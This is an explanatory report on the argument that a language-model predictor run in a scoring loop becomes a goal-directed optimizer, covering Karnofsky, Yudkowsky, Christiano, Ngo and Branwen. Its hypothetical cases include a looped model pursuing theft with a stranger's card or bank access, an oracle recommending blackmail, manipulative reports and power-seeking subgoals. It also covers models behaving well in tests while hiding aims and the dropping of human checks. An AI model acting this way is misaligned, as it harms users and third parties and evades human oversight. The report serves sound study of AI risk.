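# The argument that a predictor run in a loop becomes a goal-directed optimizer

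## What a predictor, a loop and an optimizer are

A predictor is a system trained to predict what comes next, or what would follow from an action, rather than to bring anything about. The best-known example is the raw form of the language models behind today's chatbots. Such a system seems safe because it seems to have no goals, but many writers on AI risk think this safety is easily lost. A short program can use a predictor to generate possible actions and predict the result of each, then score the predictions, carry out the best action, feed the outcome back to the predictor and repeat. These writers argue that the program and the predictor together then pursue goals, even if the predictor alone does not. Others answer that the goals a language model shows in such a loop come from the human text it imitates, or that engineers can run loops like this without creating an agent.

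### Predictors

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model. In this stage, a network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to make the correct token more likely.

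A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation helps anyone. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess about what would follow such a line in a document.

The argument about loops needs a predictor that can also predict what would happen if a given action were taken. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys such systems, which it calls text world models. A text world model takes a situation and a candidate action and returns a description of the situation that would follow, such as the web page after a click, the terminal output after a command, or the user's reply to a question. Some developers train a model specially for this, while others prompt an existing language model to do it.

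Few models in public use are still pure predictors. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages of training after the first: on instructions and good responses to them, on human preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a checker can confirm as correct. A model that has gone through all three has been trained partly to achieve results. The argument applies most clearly to a base model, but most of the relevant experiments use models with the later training, which makes their results harder to interpret.

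### Three loops

In this report, a loop is a program that calls a predictor repeatedly and uses earlier outputs or their results in later calls. For example, a program could plan a weekend by the sea by calling a language model several times and including its earlier answers in each new prompt.

Writing even a simple itinerary takes a loop, because one call to the model yields only a set of probabilities for a single token. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the existing text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this process, called the token loop, until the model produces a marker that ends the response. Each choice changes the probabilities for the next. In the textbook example, adding "all" to the phrase raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.77. If the itinerary has the traveller boarding a train on Saturday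 morning, later lines will probably mention a station, but nothing in the token loop checks whether the train exists.

The act-and-observe loop does check the results of actions. The model can write a command, such as a search for trains, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model sees next. If the trains are sold out, the model may then search for buses. The software that does this is called the scaffold, and it contains the loop, the memory, the tools and the rule for stopping. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Willison deliberately left out who sets the goal, since in some products another model sets it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the model itself still predicts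 tokens, with actions added to what it can generate.

In the generate-score-select loop, a program gets several candidate plans, obtains a forecast of how each would turn out, scores the forecasts (on cost and hours at the beach, say) and keeps the plan with the highest score. It can do this once and give the traveller the winning itinerary. Or it can carry out only the first step of the winning plan, observe the result and start again, which makes it an act-and-observe loop as well. The argument is about this combined version.

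Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built one for using websites and called it WebDreamer. At each step a language model, GPT-4o, proposes some actions and strikes out the irrelevant ones. For each that remains, a model describes how the page would change. GPT-4o then rates the imagined result as task complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several such ratings. In symbols, with *o* for the current page and *a* for a candidate action:

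chosen action = the *a* that maximizes score(sim(*o*, *a*))

The program carries out that action, reads the new page and starts again, until the model issues a stop, the steps run out or the system keeps repeating itself. Gu and colleagues had the system imagine outcomes first because some actions on a real website, such as submitting an order, can't be undone, so it can't try every path and back out of the bad ones. WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without looking ahead. It completed 35% when the simulator was a smaller model that the team had trained by next-token prediction to describe the effects of actions. So a component that only described the effects of actions could supply most of the foresight, although GPT-4o still did the scoring.

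This design has become standard since 2024. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model proposes actions and scores each predicted result from 1 to 10, while a separate model makes the predictions. The first model's weights stay frozen, so it does not learn between steps, and only the text it sees changes.

It is less clear how much the predictions contribute to the loop's success. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested a loop of WebDreamer's type in a simulated household described in text, where the agent has to find, heat, clean and place objects. The baseline, which scored candidate actions and took the best without imagining any outcomes, finished 81.3% of 134 games. When the model also wrote out what it expected each action to reveal, success rose to 90.3%, yet about two thirds of the target objects it imagined finding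 were not there. A note listing only what the agent had last seen at each place, with no predictions, produced two thirds of the same gain. Much of the benefit here seems to have come from putting relevant facts next to each option when the model chose. A loop can therefore score well with poor forecasts, so a good score is weak evidence that its model predicts outcomes well.

One loop can also run inside another. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Dyna-Think, which trains a model to predict the results of several actions within its written reasoning and then commit to the most promising one. The model generates, scores and selects the actions within the token loop, without an outside program to choose among them.

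### What makes a loop an optimizer

As a working definition, an optimizer is a process that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high on some measure, out of many it could have reached. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, has no accepted formal definition of an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems in that field, says people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

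A rough test of whether a system is goal-directed is to interfere with it. If the traveller's train is cancelled and the system finds a bus that still gets the traveller to the beach by Saturday noon, and if it copes equally well with a full hotel or a lost password, then its behaviour is goal-directed. It reaches the same outcome when circumstances change, as if it wanted that outcome. In this debate, "goal-directed" describes only what a system does under disturbance, and leaves open whether it has desires or experiences.

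"Consequentialist" is a narrower term than "optimizer". In ethics it refers to a moral theory, but writers on AI use it for a system that picks actions by their predicted effects on the world. Natural selection is an optimizer but not a consequentialist, because it produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything. A chess program does forecast, but only what happens on the board. People worry about a consequentialist whose options include spending money, writing to strangers and running code.

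Most of these distinctions are older than the field of AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) distinguished machines that have purposes from those that do not. On their account, a clock has no purpose because its movement, though orderly, is not directed at a final condition. If someone moves an ordinary clock's hands forward an hour, it stays an hour fast. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because it corrects itself. In their comparison of living things, an amoeba and a cat both behave in a goal-directed way, but only the cat predicts. The amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

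Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated two meanings of "feedback" that are easily confused. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input, as in certain amplifiers. In the narrow sense, the machine's distance from a goal controls what it does next. A screensaver that computes each frame from the last has feedback only in the broad sense, because it isn't heading for any outcome, however long it runs. The same is true of the bare token loop. Its output returns as input, but nothing in the loop compares that output with a goal, although the text may describe someone pursuing one. Looping alone therefore doesn't make a system an optimizer; something in the loop must also measure results and use the measurement to choose the next move.

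A machine can have a goal and feedback about that goal and still be a bad optimizer. In an example from the same paper, a machine that chases a moving light but corrects too strongly swings wider and wider and misses it.

One further distinction will matter: choosing the best of many finished candidates (selection) differs from steering through events where each action counts (control).

### Five routes to goal-directed behaviour

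An outer loop is only one way in which a language model might come to behave as if it had goals. In 2022 somebody asked online why a program that outputs predicted text should ever start trying to achieve things in the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered with five ways it could happen:

1. The model may imitate an agent. People write a great deal while pursuing goals, and a good predictor of their text will continue in the same vein.
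2. Somebody may use the model to predict which actions came before a stated outcome. Christiano's template was "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____". Put in the outcome you want, and the completion is a suggestion for getting it.
3. The model may learn goal-directed thinking inside its own weights. Any predictor has to settle what to work out and what to keep in memory. If it can settle some of that better by forecasting the results, training will tend to favour models that do.
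4. Developers may train the model further by reinforcement learning to accomplish a goal, which could strengthen one of the other routes or create goal-directed behaviour from scratch.
5. An outer loop may use the model to predict the consequences of many different actions, and select actions on that basis.

Christiano thought imitation was the most common of these at the time, and not very dangerous as long as the model imitates someone with good aims. Outcome-conditioned prediction, reinforcement learning and the outer loop worried him more, because people would have a reason to use them. They get more out of a model than imitation alone, especially once the model is better than any human it could copy. Goal-directed thinking inside the weights was the most speculative, with no concerning examples by 2022. It was also the worst case, since a model with its own aims might behave well in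 tests to further those aims.

Christiano added that real systems would probably mix the routes. Current systems do, since developers now routinely train models with reinforcement learning and release products that run them in act-and-observe scaffolds. The person who had asked the question said in 2026 that the answer now seemed obvious.

The argument that a predictor in a loop becomes an optimizer is about the outer loop. The main rival explanations of the same behaviour are imitation and goal-directed thinking inside the weights. Suppose a looped model, told to book the seaside weekend cheaply, starts trying to get into the traveller's bank account. The loop may have generated that option and scored it highly. The model may have been continuing the story of an unscrupulous assistant, a common character in fiction. Or training may have left a tendency in the weights to seek access wherever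 possible. These cases may look identical from outside, but a better scoring rule would help mainly in the first and might do nothing in the third.

### The argument in premises

Premises 1 to 3 below support the claim that a predictor run in a loop becomes an optimizer. The further claim that this optimizer is dangerous also depends on premises 4 to 6, which a person can reject while accepting the first three.

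- Premise 1: A good enough predictor can say, over a wide range of subjects, what would probably follow from an action, although nobody trained it to bring anything about.
- Premise 2: Ordinary software can place that predictor in a loop which generates candidate actions, scores their predicted outcomes, carries out the best and feeds back the result.
- Premise 3: The system as a whole then reliably reaches outcomes that rank high on its score, even when circumstances change. It is therefore a goal-directed optimizer, whatever is true of the predictor inside it.
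- Premise 4: Better predictions, better scoring and more candidates make the system more capable, so that it can achieve things which the same predictor, asked once, could not.
- Premise 5: Such loops will get built, because a system that acts is worth more to people than one that only answers, and because a capable predictor that somebody asks how to reach a goal may itself propose building one.
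- Premise 6: A capable optimizer with a wide choice of actions will tend to pick some that secure access, money or its own continued operation, even if nobody asked for them. These are instrumental subgoals, things that help with almost any goal.
- Conclusion: A predictor's own lack of goals does not make the systems that people build from it safe.

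## The claim that prediction, scoring and a loop already make a planner

The idea that a short program can turn a predictor into a planner goes back at least to 2011. The clearest version of that program came from Holden Karnofsky, who wanted to show that a powerful AI need not act on its own. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. In emails about the institute with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he described a "Google Maps AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Google Maps works out a route to the destination it is given and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky imagined a system that would do the same for any goal.

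### Karnofsky's sketch

Karnofsky wrote the system out as a few lines of code, which do the following:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring function, a rule that gives any outcome a number.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action, using a fixed body of data.
4. Score the predicted outcome.
5. If the score beats the best so far, store this action as the new leader, then go back to step 2.
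6. When the list runs out, report the leader to the user.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step required more than people and computers could already do at the time. That step would copy the human ability to predict onto better hardware and supply it with more data than a person could take in. For scoring, the system only had to understand a request as well as another person would. Its report would break the plan into parts, like a route map, and give forecasts for different times and assumptions.

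In symbols, with *A* for the list of actions, *D* for the data, *f* for the predictor and *U* for the scoring function:

a* = argmax over *a* in *A* of U(f(*a*, *D*))

"Argmax" means the *a* that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. WebDreamer, the website-using system described earlier, applies the same rule to a handful of candidate actions instead of all of them.

A real predictor usually gives probabilities rather than one definite outcome, so the program has to average the scores:

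a* = argmax over *a* in *A* of the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*, *D*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*, *D*) is the probability of outcome *o* if somebody takes action *a*. Suppose a traveller scores 10 for reaching the beach by noon on the train, 12 for doing so on the bus, which is cheaper, and 0 for arriving late. The train has a 90% chance of arriving by noon, so its average score is 9. The bus has only a 60% chance, so its average is 7.2, and the train is the better choice.

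Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what happens to a* after it is calculated, which neither formula covers. The forum post *Tools versus agents* sets out the two definitions from Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. Both systems begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. The code differs by only one word in the last line, "report" or "execute", which comes after all the steps that determine how good the plan is.

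In the same critique, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. This is right in the sense that the program pushes the world towards a high score only if somebody acts on its answer. But the 2011 sketch does contain a function called "utility", and it finds that function's maximum every time it runs.

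Tallinn wrote that it would take only a trivial "master" program to turn the predictor into a powerful optimizer. For example, the program could repeatedly ask the predictor which packets of data to send over the internet so as to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. Karnofsky thought the design would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, and safe with a well-meaning one. Karnofsky compared letting it act by itself to hooking a car up to Google Maps, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

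Strictly, the change takes two edits, neither of them to the predictor. The first puts "execute" in the last line of Karnofsky's program. Because his data are fixed, the program would then act once and stop, and would do nothing if the traveller's train were later cancelled. The second edit lets it recover by adding each new observation to *D* and running the whole search again, which is why Tallinn's master program queries the predictor repeatedly. With both edits, the system meets the test for goal-directed behaviour if the parts work well enough.

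### Yudkowsky's reply: the parts that do the work

That proviso was the subject of a reply in 2012 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky concentrated on the lines above the last one, and began with the list of all possible actions. No real planner goes through such a list, and Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky would have started with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. It keeps a set of half-built routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

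g(*n*) + h(*n*)

where g(*n*) is the cost of the route so far, up to junction *n*, and h(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the cheapest route. A faster version, weighted A*, multiplies h(*n*) by some number *w* greater than 1. It looks at fewer roads, but the route it returns may cost up to *w* times as much as the cheapest.

Many routes may fall within that margin, and the details of the algorithm, as well as the score, determine which one it returns. The choice hardly matters for a drive between two towns, but it could matter a great deal for a plan to cure a disease, because two plans with nearly equal scores may differ completely in everything the scoring function leaves out.

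Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. A program can predict exactly what any sequence of turns will do to a cube, and it can score the sequence exactly by counting the turns. Finding good sequences was still hard. It took researchers 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. So a planner needs a way to choose which candidates to try, as well as a predictor and a scorer. Yudkowsky also concluded that Karnofsky's faster human predictor would have to do original research and write its own code to out-plan people, because people got to 20 moves by inventing a new algorithm and running it on computers.

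Yudkowsky listed four parts of the sketch that nobody had explained: how the system understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds good plans without trying them all, and how it explains its choice. Language models now supply at least a rough version of each, so the complaint that the parts are missing is much weaker than it was in 2012. The parts still shape the answer, particularly where one model fills several roles, as in WebDreamer, because something the model overlooks when proposing options may also be overlooked when it scores them.

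The explanation part worried Yudkowsky for a separate reason. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. A user who has to take answer after answer on trust will eventually ask for plans that people can understand. The system must then choose among possible explanations by predicting how the reader will respond. With *r* for a possible report and *V* for a score on the reader's response:

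r* = argmax over *r* of V(f(*r*, *D*))

This is the same formula as before, but the report is now an action. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader's comment on the debate, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient gives up hope and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

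That failure could occur if the score rewards the accuracy of what the user ends up believing. If the score rewards a good final outcome instead, the system may tell the user something false that happens to lead to that outcome. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

The example doesn't apply to Karnofsky's sketch as written, because the report is a fixed display and none of the sketch's lines search over possible wordings. It applies once developers select reports for their effect on readers. Chatbot developers do this when they train models on human preferences between answers, but that selection happens during training. It can teach a model to please its readers, which is a less serious problem than a model searching, each time it answers a question, for the words that will get that particular reader to act.

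### Yudkowsky's later version: the danger is in the search

By 2021 Yudkowsky was describing the structure more abstractly. In conversations with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, published that year, he speaks of a search for inputs to "a result function and then a result-scoring function" that produce a high score. The inputs and the two functions are the *a*, *f* and *U* of Karnofsky's loop, but Yudkowsky's description doesn't assume any particular program. He kept it abstract deliberately, because when he used the word "consequentialism", people tended to take it for one formal design, then propose a slightly different one and assume that the problem had gone away.

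Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about a broken time machine to separate the idea from minds. The machine has no thoughts and makes no forecasts, but it emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips. It would still be dangerous, because some sequences of events that end with more paperclips also end with the people next to the machine dead. This is a fact about the world rather than about the machine's psychology. Yudkowsky said it helps, in understanding why alignment is hard, to see that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough.

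On this view, limiting a system to writing plans down gives little protection. Ngo, who thought such a planner could be much safer than an agent, suggested one that solved only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that a user could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical, which left it "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version. (A shell command is a typed instruction that runs a program.) Tallinn had made the same point ten years earlier.

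Yudkowsky also described a harmless plan-writer, a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. Its output is a high-level plan, and it is safe because no search went into it. The danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan.

A planner's search can become far stronger without any new training. When Ngo asked what it would mean to "crank up" an AI, Yudkowsky answered that it meant running it with "larger bounds on the for loops", on more processors. A for loop repeats some steps a set number of times, like steps 2 to 5 of Karnofsky's sketch, and the bound is that number. If a planner considers *k* actions at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has *k*^*d* sequences to choose from. With the same predictor and scoring function, and ten actions at each step, looking three steps ahead gives a thousand sequences and looking six steps ahead gives a million.

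DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero predicts how a game might continue and searches through the possibilities, so its operators have a dial they can turn up to make it search more deeply. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had no such dial, because it did a fixed amount of computation for each token. This was part of why he thought AGI was unlikely to look exactly like GPT-3. He thought the system that killed people would probably be one that got more dangerous when somebody turned up a dial.

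For a while, language models did look like a different kind of system. In April 2023, a contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides of the 2012 dispute "fairly wrong", writing that models had become far more general than the tool camp expected but were "extremely non-agentic".

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that wrote out long reasoning before answering and became more accurate the longer it reasoned. By 2026 leading models commonly had a setting for how much effort to spend on a question. Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as lacking such a dial therefore no longer fits its successors, and the warning about systems with a dial now applies to them.

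o1 uses extra computation somewhat differently from MuZero, however. A model that reasons for longer produces one long text, in which it may try out options and drop them, and no outside program has to build and search a tree. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure predictor. With a base model, the outer loop has to use the extra computation, by generating more candidates or forecasting further ahead.

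### Powerful plans and the chess objection

Raymond Arnold's 2022 post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* discusses why a strong search would turn up harmful plans if nobody asked for harm. The post is a lightly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It begins with an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nearly all the plans fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and power, the usual instrumental subgoals. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them.

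So far the claim is only about which plans are on the list, and nobody has chosen or acted on one. But an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would have to pick its answer from that list, and would probably pick a harmful plan. The post argues that inspecting each plan before following it may not protect even a careful user, who may not recognise the harmful ones and might have to read a huge number of plans before reaching a good one. On this account, alignment is hard exactly when the task is hard, because only a hard task needs a powerful plan.

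One reader doubted that the rarity of good plans was such an obstacle. Picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of selection, or seven yes-or-no choices, and picking out a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33. If 7 are feasible, 33 may be too, provided there is a reliable way to tell good plans from bad. Another reader answered that telling them apart was the hard part. If judging a plan takes ten hours of thought, judging a hundred million takes more than 100,000 years. The first reader replied that a system doesn't need to find a good plan by luck, because it can learn by comparing two bad attempts and moving towards the better one. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. By the end, the two readers were arguing about the quality of the scorer rather than the number of bad plans.

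Another problem with the counting argument is that "most plans" gives every possible plan equal weight, but a loop built on a language model doesn't draw its candidates that way. The model proposes the sort of thing people write, which for a shopping website means ordinary clicks. A program that keeps the best of a few such proposals never evaluates most possible plans. The counting argument gets stronger as the search widens, or as training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

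In the comments on the post, Ngo objected that the argument proves too much. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with nine other tasks, ranging from winning a chess game against a grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. They included writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and solving alignment itself. The argument's wording works equally well for all nine, but chess programs already search and evaluate far better than any person, and they are harmless. Ngo was willing to grant the argument for taking over the galaxy, but the post had not explained why curing cancer should be dangerous like that task rather than harmless like chess.

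Ngo guessed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would be safe. A commenter reasoned that the problem is hard but isolated from the real world, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled with it. This does not establish how hard and how entangled a task must be before it becomes dangerous.

The most direct reply was that chess is safe because programmers can describe all the options. A chess program can only make chess moves. A person ordered to beat a grandmaster by any available means would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of studying the game. For a harder contest, the person might seek money and influence. Another reader kept the task and the score the same but imagined an oracle that could recommend any action at all. It advised asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster, realising that the opponent knew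 about an affair, would lose on purpose.

Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do these tasks better, but denied that doing them very well required one. Ngo asked about the first AI able to do each task, while the replies described what an extremely powerful one would do. The chess reply therefore shows that a system with a wide choice of actions could use blackmail, but not that the first system able to win would choose it.

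A further comment argued that open-ended tasks need a loop anyway. Nobody can write out a complete plan for a long programme of biological experiments, because each result changes what to try next. With five possible results per experiment, ten experiments have nearly ten million possible histories. A useful oracle must therefore either recommend running a reasoning system that will deal with events as they happen, or give one step at a time and wait for the user to report the result. The second option is an act-and-observe loop in which a person relays the steps and results. The commenter conceded that curing cancer might not need this, if very fast trial and error were enough.

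### Which part carries the weight

The danger could come from any of three parts of the formula: the set of actions *A*, the scoring function *U* or the predictor *f*. To compare them, suppose a program plans the seaside weekend and gives each option one point per hour on the beach, minus one point for every £20 spent.

| Option | Hours on the beach | Cost to the traveller | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
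| Take the train | 8 | £80 | 4 |
| Take the bus | 6 | £20 | 5 |
| Take the train on a stranger's bank card | 8 | £0 | 8 |

If *A* contains only the timetable, the program picks the bus. With the same predictor and score, it picks the theft if *A* contains anything a computer can do online. A worse predictor has a milder effect. If it wrongly forecasts that taking the bus would leave three hours on the beach, the timetable version picks the train, and the traveller spends £60 more than necessary. A better scoring function can rule out the theft, say by subtracting 100 points for any crime. That works until the search finds a trick its designer didn't think of, such as a false complaint that gets the fare refunded.

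Chess supports the same ranking. A chess program predicts the effect of each move perfectly, has an exact definition of winning and searches very deeply, but it isn't dangerous. Accurate prediction and deep search are therefore not enough to make a program dangerous without a wide choice of actions. Chen and Chen's household games also showed that a loop can be useful without accurate forecasts.

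Tallinn would have put more weight on the predictor. He argued that a predictor good enough for Karnofsky's purposes would itself have to be an AGI, so the prediction function was "a rug" with all the problems swept under it. Such a system might take over other resources to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is just a calculation, and that computers do complicated calculations all the time without interfering in the world.

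Karnofsky's description seems right for a single call to a language model, which only returns probabilities for a token. The predictor contributes to the danger through its breadth. A language model can produce some forecast for almost anything that can go into *A*, including blackmail, which a model limited to chess can't rank because it has no forecast of what blackmail would do.

Karnofsky assumed that the scoring function would interpret a request as well as a person does. If it did so for every outcome the search could reach, a wider search would only find better ways to give users what they wanted, and the remaining danger would be users who wanted something terrible. Scoring mistakes do little harm when the set of actions is narrow, because the worst available option is a poor chess move or a dull weekend. But a search over an open set of actions will tend to find the outcomes that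 the score overrates.

The weaker claim, that prediction, scoring and a loop make a planner, holds even when each part is very simple. WebDreamer counts as a planner with only a few candidate actions and a three-level score. Whether such a planner is dangerous depends mostly on how open the set of actions is, which the formula doesn't specify. The people who write the scaffold determine that when they decide which tools the loop can use.

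## The claim that competition turns tools into agents

Most of the people who decide whether an AI system can act work for organisations that have rivals. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this rivalry will push them to let AI systems act, even if they would feel safer with systems that only answer. Despite the "want" in the title, the argument doesn't need tools to have desires. Branwen's reasons were that agents get more done than tools and that they also learn more, because finding things out usually takes action.

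Branwen uses "agent" to mean an AI that developers train by reinforcement learning to choose its own actions. A tool only classifies or predicts, and people approve and carry out any actions based on its answers. A frozen predictor in a loop fits neither description exactly, so some parts of the argument apply to it better than others.

### People as the slowest step

The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When one part of a process gets faster, the unchanged parts take up more of the remaining time, and further improvement helps less and less. If the improving part took a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

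speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* gets. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, *p* is 0.5, and improving the program can at most double the trading speed.

The arithmetic is the same for slower work. If an AI takes an hour to write a report and a person takes another hour to check it, checking doubles the total time.

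| Speed of the AI | Writing | Checking | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60 min | 60 min | none | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 60 min | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 60 min | 1.98 times | 101 times |

While a person still checks the work, the speed-up never exceeds a factor of 2, but the gain from dropping the check keeps growing. A firm that has little reason to remove the person at first therefore has a strong reason later. Branwen thought that firms might then accept an AI that was worse than the person in many respects, as long as it was cheap or fast.

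Human review of a tool's plans is slow, but it is also the safety measure. The post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool asked to prevent human suffering. The tool's list of plans includes both curing all diseases and killing everyone, and somebody has to read the list and reject the second.

Branwen also doubted that human checking would stay useful. In "advanced chess", each player is a person working with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs do most of the playing and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who routinely follow a program's advice also lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who depend on satellite navigation.

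Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the game has an exact score and programs became better than any person at judging positions. A person may remain useful for much longer where the score leaves out part of what people care about. But even there, the time a person takes to check the work limits how fast the whole process can run (Amdahl's law), so a firm may drop a check that still catches errors.

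Branwen argued that even without a time limit, people rarely want advice itself. Someone who looks up a route wants to reach the destination. Karnofsky had written that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook a car up to Google Maps, but companies now sell rides in driverless cars.

YouTube used to recommend videos with a system that predicted which one a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes account of the later effects of a recommendation. In a 2019 talk that Branwen cites, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube gave up a predictor for something closer to an agent because the new system did better on the company's own measure, which may not have matched what users wanted.

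Branwen allowed that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The claim is that the competitive pressure to adopt them never goes away. A rule that everyone has to follow could still counteract that pressure, because firms that keep human checks would not have to compete with firms that drop them.

### Acting in order to know

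Branwen considered the second reason more important. He argued that an agent would differ from a tool in intelligence as well as in whether it acts, because learning and inference involve many choices about what to look at, how long to compute and what to test next, and a system that makes those choices well will learn more from the same effort.

Adaptive experiments show how large the benefit can be. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test reveals only whether it failed at the temperature tried. An engineer who fixes all the tests in advance needs nearly 1,000 to find the limit to within one degree. An engineer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests. In general, the number of tests needed to reach a precision of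 ε is proportional to 1/ε for the fixed plan and log(1/ε) for the adaptive plan.

Medical trials rarely allow gains that large, but the same principle applies. If one of three drugs soon looks much worse than the others, a fixed trial keeps giving it to a third of the patients. An adaptive trial moves patients to the two drugs that are still hard to tell apart, so fewer patients get the bad drug and the doctors learn more about which drug is best.

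Branwen's other example comes from the mathematics of queues and is known as the power of two choices. Suppose *n* customers each join one of *n* queues at random. The longest queue then grows roughly in proportion to

log *n* / log log *n*

Now let each customer look at *d* queues picked at random, where *d* is at least 2, and join the shortest. The longest queue grows only as

log log *n* / log *d*

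If we use natural logarithms and ignore constants, the first formula gives 5.3 for a million customers and 8.3 for a trillion. The second formula, with *d* = 2, gives 3.8 and 4.8. Nearly all of the improvement comes from looking at a second queue, and a third or fourth adds much less. The result supports giving a system some choice, but it gives little reason to think that adding more and more choice would keep helping.

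Branwen found similar choices at every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms select which parts of an input to weight most. Other methods let a network control how long it computes, which examples it trains on or what new data is collected. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any person, partly because it reached positions that no human game contained.

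Prediction from a fixed set of data can fail altogether, as when a robot arm has to learn to pick up objects. Random movements almost never pick one up, so a collection of them contains no successes to learn from. A system that can try its best guess, see what went wrong and try again will eventually learn to do it. Branwen conceded that such agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

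These examples show that choosing helps, but much of the choosing happens inside systems that everyone would call tools. Today's language models are built around attention, so by Branwen's broad use of "action", a base model takes many actions, none of which affects the outside world, before it produces a single token. Such examples can't show that agents will beat tools, because a tool can have the same mechanisms.

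Experiments, web searches and self-play do need an outer loop, but the set of actions can still be very narrow. The program that halves the temperature range can only set an oven, and AlphaGo could only place stones. If the danger depends mostly on how open the set of actions is, the need to experiment doesn't by itself lead to the dangerous kind of agent. It comes closer to doing so when the question is about people, because learning how buyers react to a price, or how voters react to a message, means trying it on them.

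A frozen predictor in a loop gets only part of the benefit of being an agent. It can decide what to look up and use the answer while the text stays in its context, but its weights don't change, whereas AlphaGo improved its weights by playing. Developers can later improve the predictor's weights by training it on records of its own attempts.

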